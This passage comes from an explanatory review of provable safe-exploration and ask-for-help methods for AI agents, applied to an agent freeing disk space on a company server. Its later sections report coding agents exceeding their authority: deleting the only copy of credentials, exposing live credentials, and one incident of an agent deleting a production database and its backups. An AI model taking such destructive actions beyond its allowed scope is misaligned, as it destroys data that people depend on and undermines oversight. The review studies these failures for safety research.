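| Random queries (k) | 32,000 | 1 billion |
| Threshold (ε) | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Mistakes | 360 | 22,000 |
| Total excess risk | 36% | 2% |

The agent makes about 60 times as many mistakes in the longer run, but each is a thousand times less dangerous. For the rover on the one-kilometre track, 1/σ is 500 instead of 1, which raises the bound for a trillion steps from 2% to about 52%.

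In their ICML slides, Plaut and colleagues measure excess risk as the log of the mentor's chance of survival minus the log of the agent's. A difference of 0.01 means the agent's chance is about 99% of the mentor's. This measure makes the bound larger by a factor of 1/μ₀, where μ₀ is the lowest possible chance of avoiding catastrophe on any step, so the bound requires every action to have some chance of being safe. The theorem for MDPs uses the plain sum of excess risks and does not need this condition.

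### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

The third reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. It splits the agent's regret into two parts by asking what the mentor would have earned in the states the agent actually reached:

- State-based regret is the mentor's reward in the mentor's own states, minus what the mentor's actions would earn in the agent's states.
- Action-based regret is what the mentor's actions would earn in the agent's states, minus what the agent's own actions earn there.

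Suppose a rover drives into sand on the first of 1,000 days, while its mentor stays on firm ground and collects one unit of data per day. The rover's action-based regret is 1, because even the mentor could collect no data in the sand on the remaining 999 days. Its state-based regret is 999. An algorithm that limited only action-based regret would fail to account for nearly all of this loss. The same happens in the "Heaven or Hell" problem when regret is measured from the agent's present state.

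To limit state-based regret, the proof uses the fact that the agent never observes μ. The agent behaves the same whatever μ is, so the bound on total excess risk holds for every μ that satisfies local generalisation. The proof can therefore let μ(s, a) be the probability that the next state falls in some chosen set, such as firm ground, provided the transition probabilities also satisfy local generalisation.

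Let R be the bound on total excess risk. At every step, the agent's probability of being in any given set of states is then at most R below the mentor's. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, this difference costs at most R per step, or TR over the run. If the rewards also satisfy local generalisation, the action-based regret is at most R, which gives a total of

regret ≤ (T + 1) × R

If the rewards do not satisfy this condition, the action-based regret is still at most the number of mistakes, because each mistake reduces the immediate reward by at most 1 unit. In the example with a trillion steps, R is about 2%, so the agent loses at most about 2% of the available reward relative to its mentor.

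### The theorem and the number of dimensions

For two actions, with ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), the agent's expected regret and expected number of queries are at most on the order of

- regret: L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ)
- queries: T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d + 1/σ + E[Dⁿ])

The total loss and the number of requests for help both grow more slowly than the number of steps T, so the average loss per step and the rate of asking approach zero. If there are more actions, the agent can run a separate copy of the learning algorithm for each one. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for multichain MDPs with infinitely many states.

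The exponent of k is a compromise between two requirements. Covering an n-dimensional space to within ε takes about ε^(−n) queries, so ε can't be too small. But the agent makes about T/k mistakes, ignoring logarithms, and each can add up to Lε to the total risk, so k must grow faster than εT for that risk to vanish. With the chosen ε, the exponent must lie between n/(n+1) and 1, and (2n+1)/(2n+2) is the midpoint.

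The exponent is 3/4 in one dimension, 21/22 in ten and 201/202 in 100. Ignoring all other factors, the query bound is:

| Dimensions | Queries in a million steps | Steps needed before the agent asks on 1% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 100 million |
| 10 | 534,000 | 10^44 |
| 100 | 934,000 | 10^404 |

These are upper limits, and an agent may need far fewer queries in practice. But the factors left out can make the limits much larger. Doubling the distance D multiplies Dⁿ by about 1,000 in ten dimensions. The regret bound contains the factor d log T + 1/σ, which is about 15 for a million steps if d and σ are 1. In ten dimensions with L = 1, this factor raises the regret bound to about 8 million, which is more than the mentor's maximum possible earnings of one million.

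Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 dimensions, so the guarantee is of little use to an agent that compares raw images. The agent would need a much more compact description of its situation.

Irreversibility doesn't seem to be the cause of these large numbers. Plaut and colleagues point out that in 2012 Ortner and Ryabko found a regret bound with the same exponent for MDPs that have infinitely many states and in which every error is recoverable. They also suggest giving the agent recorded data at the start so that it wouldn't have to ask questions across the whole space.

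### What the agent has to measure

The proof assumes that the agent can perfectly calculate the distance to the nearest relevant state. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build. If a faulty detector gives a distance of 0.1 when the true distance is 5, the agent may act without help in a state where its default action is fatal.

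The distance also has to reflect danger. If doctors' decisions change abruptly at 3 mm because the risk does, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm differ in risk despite their similar widths, and an agent that compares only widths would violate local generalisation. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better encoding of the situation would place these two spots far apart. The agent needs only the distances, not the encoding, and the researchers argue that detecting unfamiliar states is easier than constructing a full encoding.

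This reply weakens the assumption about the environment but requires more of the detector. Almost any environment has some encoding that separates safe states from dangerous ones, but it is hard to measure distances in that encoding before the agent knows which states are dangerous. In the research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut treats it as an open question whether standard detectors do anything equivalent. Plaut also gives an example that smoothness assumptions handle badly: two cars that pass within inches of each other are in nearly the same state as two cars that collide, but only the collision is irreparable.

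The agent must know the class of policies that its mentor's policy belongs to. Plaut and colleagues defend this assumption as standard in online learning but acknowledge that it is a limitation. It is weaker than requiring the agent to list every possible environment, but it is hard to verify when the mentor is human. For example, a doctor who decides differently after a night shift is not following a fixed policy based on the X-ray alone.

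Calculating with the class also takes a lot of computation, because the finite list of policies can have up to (41T)^d entries. For a million steps, that is 41 million entries if d = 1 and about 10^38 if d = 5. Plaut and colleagues mention techniques that might avoid writing out the list, but do not claim that their algorithm is ready for practical use.

They also assume that the agent observes its full state, and leave relaxing this assumption to future work. A rover that cannot detect a crack in its wheel may judge a slope to be familiar and rely on the mentor's earlier answers about it, even though the crack has made the slope dangerous.

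Finally, someone must always be available to answer before the agent acts. Plaut concedes that one person may not be able to supervise many agents, but argues that nobody should deploy an agent in a high-stakes setting without at least partial supervision.

### How well existing detectors work

Plaut's agenda describes an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent must jump over obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent ignored it and kept running to the right wall. The agent had no way to tell from its training whether the goal was the coin or the wall.

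The researchers then gave the agent a mentor, who took over for the rest of the level whenever the agent asked. They compared several ways for the agent to decide when to ask. Some sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at the start of randomly chosen levels. Plaut suggests that moving a small coin is a subtler change than these detectors usually have to find.

Two simple rules did best, though only moderately well. Under the first, the agent asked for help when even its preferred action had a low probability. Under the second, it asked with a fixed probability on every step, so it was more likely to have asked the longer a level lasted. Plaut notes that the second rule works only because running to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun. If the wall had been a trap, help would often have come too late.

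Language models have some usable information about their own uncertainty. Plaut and other researchers tested 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. In models trained for chat, the probability assigned to the chosen answer did not match how often such answers were correct, but answers with higher probabilities were more likely to be correct. An agent that asks for help whenever its confidence is below a threshold needs only this ordering. However, the theorem requires accurate distances, and multiple-choice questions are much simpler than a long task with irreversible steps.

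Agents based on language models can also fail to ask when they lack information. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents know when they need help, and found that agents able to solve complex tasks with full instructions did badly when the instructions were incomplete or ambiguous. The follow-up *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents with full information solved 80% to 90% of the benchmark's tasks in at least one of three attempts. With partial information and a tool for asking a person, the best result was about 30%. The benchmark measures completed tasks rather than catastrophes, but it tests how well agents decide when to ask for help, a decision that Plaut and colleagues' algorithm makes by a fixed rule.

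### When nobody can answer

Liaw and Plaut (2026) replace the mentor with a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. As Plaut describes it, their agent already has a policy that works in familiar states. On each step, it either follows this policy or abstains, which always earns a reward of 0. Following the policy in an unfamiliar state may lead to a very large loss, but the agent learns the reward only if it follows the policy.

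The rewards must be Lipschitz continuous, and following the policy must earn a positive reward at a known familiar point. If the reward there is 0.5 and the Lipschitz constant is 1, the reward at a distance of 2 is at least −1.5. The agent divides the space into small regions and tries its policy in each region close to the familiar point until it has enough evidence that the reward in that region is negative. It always abstains beyond a certain distance, which is larger for agents with a longer horizon.

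Liaw and Plaut prove that the agent's regret relative to the best possible choices grows more slowly than the number of steps. But they assume that each state is drawn independently from a fixed distribution. An action can therefore cause a large loss but cannot affect later states, so their model contains no traps.

Researchers have tested a similar option, quitting the task, with language models. In an experiment from Plaut's agenda, 12 models carried out 144 simulated tasks with tools such as web browsers. When the models were told to quit if they could not rule out negative consequences, their average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and their helpfulness score fell by 0.03. Mentioning only that they could quit raised the safety score by 0.17. Another language model assigned the scores, and the experiment did not test whether a general reminder to be careful would have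 worked as well.

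## Whether the guarantees extend to open-ended agents

A language-model agent acts by generating text, such as commands for a computer, and people give it tasks that its designers did not list in advance. Suppose a company's server is almost out of disk space, and an employee tells an agent to free 200 GB. The agent can read files, move them to a trash folder or delete them permanently. Some folders hold caches that software can rebuild in minutes. Others hold old database copies, one of which is the only record of last year's orders. Deleting that copy would be a catastrophe because no later action could recover the data.

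### What the theorems would need on a server

The company can easily supply a seed set, since reading files and clearing caches are known to be safe. But if the caches hold only 60 GB, SafeOpt would have to free the rest by certifying other deletions based on their similarity to safe ones. It also needs a safety measurement after every test, and deleting the orders database might cause no visible problem until an auditor asks for it six months later. Meanwhile, SafeOpt would record the deletion as safe and extend its safe set to similar files.

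The closest thing to a Lyapunov function is the number of steps needed to restore the original files, as in the returnability procedure for finite MDPs. This number is one for a file in the trash and infinite for a file whose last copy is gone. A program could calculate it from backup records and forbid any action that makes it infinite, which would protect the orders database. But moving files to a trash folder on the same disk frees no space, so the rule helps only if the company has storage elsewhere. Restoring a file also doesn't undo what happened while it was missing, such as a service failing and losing customers' orders.

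Kosoy's agent would need a list of hypotheses about which files matter. Forty large folders, each either needed or not, give about a trillion combinations, and Kosoy's bound was already uninformative for 100 hypotheses in the earlier example. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent needs no such list, but nobody can compute with its set of world-models. The agent's protection may also end once the mentor has deleted one old database copy.

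Plaut and colleagues' agent would compare each situation with those where it has already asked for help. Their upper bound on requests for help grows with the number of values used to describe a situation. With 1,000 values, the way the bound scales allows requests on more than 99% of the first million steps.

A more basic problem is that two files can look identical to the agent when only one has a backup. A mentor who knows this would delete the backed-up file and keep the other. The distance between the two situations is zero, but copying the deletion to the file without a backup is dangerous. Local generalisation assumes that the added risk is at most L times the distance, and no value of L satisfies this here.

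This premise fails first in the disk-space case. It fails even with a correct seed set and a perfect mentor, because the facts that make a deletion dangerous are often not in the file. The agent could tell the two files apart by looking for backup records, but it cannot find out from the server whether an auditor will want one of them next year.

### The largest systems with a proof

Robotics provides the best evidence on how far safe exploration scales. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that learns a model of a system's dynamics and considers only policies whose expected cost stays within a budget under every plausible model. It first picks the policies that lead to states where the model is most uncertain, then switches to earning reward. Every episode's policy provably meets the budget with probability at least 1 − δ, given a seed set of safe policies,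 Lipschitz continuity and a bound on the RKHS norm of the dynamics. The number of episodes needed to guarantee a near-optimal result grows with at least the sixth power of episode length, so making episodes ten times as long multiplies that number by at least a million.

The version with Gaussian processes ran for ten episodes on a simulated pendulum and a simulated cart with a pole attached, with no unsafe behavior. For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and used the disagreement among them to measure uncertainty. Because networks with random initial weights cannot predict danger, this agent had 200,000 warm-up steps during which unsafe actions did not count. Afterwards it broke the safety limits much less often than rival methods. This approach would not work on the company's server, where the warm-up would mean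 running 200,000 unrestricted commands.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) instead starts from a cautious policy trained in simulation or on recorded data. At each step, its algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes its proposed action and then follows the cautious policy. The agent takes the action if the total is below the budget, and otherwise the cautious policy takes over.

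Suppose the server agent is allowed to cause up to ten minutes of outages and has already caused four. It may try a deletion that could cause up to five more minutes, but not one that could cause seven. The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode. Wendl and colleagues leave open how to guarantee that the agent avoids particular states, which is closer to what the orders database needs.

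Finding the worst plausible model is intractable, so SOOPER adds a penalty for uncertainty to each step's cost, and the proof requires this penalty to be large. With four state variables, γ = 0.99, a confidence multiplier of 2, noise of 0.1 and costs and kernel values of at most 1, an uncertainty of 0.01 about the next state adds about 59 to the cost of that step. An agent with an ordinary budget would rarely leave the cautious policy until its model was extremely accurate.

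In five simulated tasks, SOOPER was the only method tested that stayed within the safety limits throughout. It also worked with 64-by-64-pixel images compressed by a pretrained network. In the most demanding test, a real remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three obstacles, with 60 control decisions per second. Over five repetitions, SOOPER met the safety constraint during training and ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy.

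The reasoning in the safety proof still holds for neural networks. If the true dynamics lie within the model's stated uncertainty, the cost estimate is high enough and the cautious policy takes over in time. The norm bound implies this condition with high probability for a Gaussian process, but for a neural network ensemble, Wendl and colleagues can only report that the uncertainty estimates were reliable in their experiments.

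*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier methods gave up their guarantees by approximating the worst-case calculation with heuristics. Its algorithm draws random versions of the dynamics from a Gaussian process and requires a policy to meet a tightened budget under all of them. With enough samples, at least one is probably close to the true dynamics. For 99% confidence and a norm bound of 2, the paper's formula requires at least 14,000 samples with four state variables and 120 billion with twelve. The researchers found that far fewer were enough in practice. They also built a version with neural ensembles, but the formula doesn't cover it.

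A proof can cover a neural network if the agent learns only part of it. *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (2026) gives a guarantee of safety at all times while the controller learns the parameters of the output layer. A language model has no comparably small part that contains all the uncertainty about a company's server.

ActSafe, SOOPER and the algorithm by Vignola and colleagues also learn in episodes, with a reset after each one. Wendl and colleagues name learning from a single run without resets as an open problem. The server can be reset only if somebody has made a complete copy of it.

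### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

The predictions of an ensemble's networks tend to diverge when a robot reaches a state far from its training data. It is less clear what counts as unfamiliar to a language model. Its training data probably included many deletion commands, so a deletion command is familiar even on an unfamiliar server. Standard detectors had trouble detecting a displaced coin in Plaut's CoinRun experiment, and a missing backup is harder to detect.

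*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests whether ten language models notice small changes that matter, using 48 pairs of scenarios designed to differ in a single feature. In one pair, a user asks for generated files to be cleaned up, and the proposed action either moves a thumbnail to the trash, where it stays for 30 days, or deletes it permanently. The two proposals have almost the same text, but a useful similarity measure would have to place them far apart.

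When an action was made irreversible, the share of trials in which the models chose to act fell by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65 points. Across all the pairs, the models' decisions moved in the expected direction in 46% to 71% of cases. These figures are rough because 13 of the 24 pairs that changed the stakes or reversibility also changed something else.

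Average accuracy can hide this weakness. Pochampally wrote a three-line keyword rule that agreed with human annotators more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only nine of the 48 pairs.

On server tasks, agents noticed missing information more readily than danger. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the instructions for 69 types of software maintenance, such as deleting old files or restarting a service. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the instructions described a contained system, and in 64.0% when they described the same operation on a shared or production system where a mistake would spread and could not be undone.

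The agents did ask more often when it was unclear which object the user meant. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, whereas a dangerous command with a clear target does not. An instruction to delete the orders database by name would be a dangerous command with a clear target.

### A coverage guarantee for asking

An older method can guarantee a success rate without measuring similarity or knowing how accurate the model is. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied conformal prediction, a statistical method for building sets of answers that usually include the right one, to robots with a language model as planner. For the disk-space agent, it would work like this:

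1. Engineers collect N typical tasks with a known correct next step. For each, the model lists several options, plus "an option not listed here", and gives each a probability.
2. The engineers record one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. This is the task's score.
3. For a permitted failure rate ε, they sort the scores and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q.
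4. In a new task, the agent keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If only one is left, it carries out that option. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

With 400 tasks and ε = 15%, q is the 341st smallest score. If q is 0.85, the agent keeps options with a probability of at least 15%. Suppose the model gives 70% to clearing a cache and 20% to deleting an old database copy. Both stay on the list, so the agent asks.

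The proof assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the other 400. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 401, so the chance that it is among the lowest 341 is at least 341/401, or just over 85%. When it is, the correct option is on the agent's list, and either the agent carries it out or the person selects it. If the model's probabilities are poor, the lists get longer and the agent asks the person more often, but the guarantee still holds.

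This 85% is an average over possible sets of 400 tasks. For one particular set, the same calculation guarantees only about 81% with 99% confidence, so Ren and colleagues set a stricter target. For a task with several steps, they use the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step, which extends the guarantee to the whole task. In their experiments, the method needed 10% to 24% less human help than the alternatives.

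The guarantee is much too weak for rare catastrophes. With 400 labelled tasks, the method cannot guarantee a failure rate below 1/401, or about 0.25%, unless the agent keeps every option and therefore always asks. Guaranteeing a rate of one in a million would take about a million labelled tasks. The method also counts all failures equally, so the permitted failures could all be lost databases. If the company changes its backup system, the old tasks may no longer represent new ones, in which case the proof no longer applies.

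### Whether current agents ask

In more recent studies, agents mostly decided for themselves when to ask. Pochampally first had each model judge whether to proceed with a proposed action, then gave it the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. All ten models asked less often when carrying out the tasks, although they could always ask. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of judgments but in only 4.2% of tasks. The cause is unknown because the two tests differed in several ways; for example, the second never mentioned permission. A company that tested its agent only by asking what it would do could badly overestimate its caution.

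Ji and colleagues gave coding agents instructions of varying clarity and let them run without requiring them to confirm actions. Each agent combined a language model with a framework, the software that runs the model's commands. A run crossed a boundary if the agent changed the wrong object or did more than necessary.

| Framework and model | Asked the user | Crossed a boundary | Did only the intended action |
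|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 44.5% | 27.0% | 21.4% |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 38.3% | 27.9% | 19.8% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 31.8% | 32.6% | 15.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5% | 32.2% | 25.3% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 1.7% | 46.3% | 36.8% |

The agent that asked least crossed the most boundaries, mainly because it acted most often. When the agents acted, they crossed a boundary 56% to 68% of the time, and those that asked more were not clearly more accurate. When the instruction named the exact target, 68% of completed actions were safe, compared with 9% when the target was most ambiguous. Many of the instructions were deliberately vague, so these rates don't predict how often accidents happen in ordinary use.

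*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that closely resembles the disk-space case. A user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to a project, and one is the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A cautious agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but three of the four products tested deleted the credentials.

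Over about 7,500 runs, agents in the three more permissive frameworks exceeded their authority in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the framework and model. In OpenHands, which asks before continuing, the range was 0.2% to 4.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate varied from 1.1% to 27.7% across frameworks. *SNARE* (2026) reports a rate of about one in five for harmless requests, but it adapted its scenarios to provoke this behaviour.

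Clear written limits help a great deal. When Qu and colleagues removed a statement of what the agent was allowed to touch from otherwise identical instructions, Claude Code's rate of overreach rose from 0% to 17.1%. When Pochampally gave three models an explicit policy in ordinary language, they correctly decided whether to act or ask at least 97% of the time, and all six errors were unnecessary questions. The company could therefore tell its agent never to delete a file permanently without a second copy. But a few hundred successful tests can't show that the agent would break this rule less than once in a million deletions.

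An agent can also investigate before it acts. In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, Oh and Ok (2026) have the agent predict the effect of each action that would change something, list specific ways the prediction could be wrong, and test them without changing anything. For example, the server agent might list the possibility that a program still uses a database copy, then check which programs have it open. On difficult tasks in a simulated set of apps, this method raised the success rate by 15 to 25 percentage points over the best alternative. It directly addresses the problem of identical-looking files, but gives no bound on the errors that the agent fails to list.

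### When the mentor is slow, inattentive or less able

The theorems assume that asking the mentor carries no penalty and that the answer arrives immediately. If the server gains 2 GB of data per hour and has 50 GB left, doing nothing is safe for only 25 hours. If the agent asks for help on Friday evening, the disk may fill up long before a reply arrives on Monday. Wendl and colleagues criticise an earlier algorithm because it relies on an emergency stop that can in effect stop time in any state. Waiting for a mentor relies on much the same assumption.

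A mentor who answers quickly may not be paying attention. According to Ji and colleagues, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, and it introduced a more automatic mode in response to approval fatigue. The figure doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the proposals may deserve approval. But suppose 2% of an agent's proposed deletions would destroy needed data and the mentor notices only half of these. Each prompt carries a 1% risk of losing needed data, and the chance of at least one loss in 100 prompts is about 63%. Asking more often could increase the risk if it makes the mentor less attentive, and none of the theorems includes this effect.

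Approving an action is also different from choosing one. In the algorithms of Kosoy and of Plaut and colleagues, the mentor chooses the action. An agent that asks "May I delete this?" instead relies on a person to recognise danger. Cohen and Hutter point out that even a mentor who is safe to follow may be unable to do this.

The answer to an agent's question may not tell it what to do, either. Pochampally replied to every question from the agents with the same approval, but a plain "yes" does not tell an agent whether to delete files now or after the next backup. Simple requests for permission led to the intended action 97.5% of the time, while questions about timing did so only a third of the time.

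Different people would also give different answers. Three annotators labelled Pochampally's scenarios, and all three agreed on only 79 of 156. If the answer depends on who is on duty, the company's staff do not act as the single mentor that Plaut and colleagues' theorem assumes.

A less able mentor also sets a lower standard. If an employee destroys needed data in one cleanup out of 200, the agent of Plaut and colleagues can do so just as often and still match its mentor. Kosoy's theorem assumes an advisor who never takes a fatal action, and an employee who doesn't know what the orders database is for can't be relied on to meet that condition.

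### Proving safety against a world-model

Some researchers hope to get a guarantee without relying on the agent to know when to ask. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system with three parts: a world-model of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world-model.

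A server suits this approach better than most environments do. Software determines what a delete command does, so the world-model can represent its effects very accurately. The specification could require that every original file can be restored within an hour from storage that the agent has no permission to change. The verifier would reject any command that it could not prove acceptable. Nobody would have to understand the neural network that proposed the command, and the same check would apply to a more capable model. Ji and colleagues recommend a simpler version, in which the operating system intercepts destructive commands and blocks them or asks for confirmation, regardless of why the model issued them.

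Scientist AI, Bengio's proposed predictor without goals, could help with harms that nobody can write down as a rule. A predictor trained on the company's contracts and correspondence might estimate a 30% chance that somebody will need the orders database, even though no file on the server records that need. Better models and more data should improve such estimates.

One objection is that a proof covers only what is in the specification. The restorability rule would let the agent publish the company's passwords, because publishing them deletes nothing. This is a realistic risk, since all four agents in an example from *SNARE* exposed live credentials during a routine database migration. Designers can add a rule about passwords, but only if they anticipate the problem.

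The world-model can also be wrong about what the agent can reach. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which an agent was reportedly working in a company's staging environment, a separate system for testing. The user intended it to stay there, but nothing enforced that limit, and the agent deleted the production database and its backups. A proof based on a world-model that contained only the staging environment would not have covered this danger.

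Scientist AI has a different weakness, which is that it needs data about harm. A lost file does harm only when somebody looks for it, and many losses never appear in an incident report. The predictor may therefore learn which losses people report rather than which ones do harm, the problem that Bengio and colleagues described with their two theories of harm. The search for the most cautious plausible theory, already intractable for a robot's dynamics, would also be harder for a company's files, employees and legal duties.

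Even with a correct verifier, the agent may be unable to finish the task. If the caches hold 60 GB and the company has no other storage, no deletion beyond the caches satisfies the restorability rule. The agent has to stop 140 GB short, and somebody at the company has to decide which data the company can do without.
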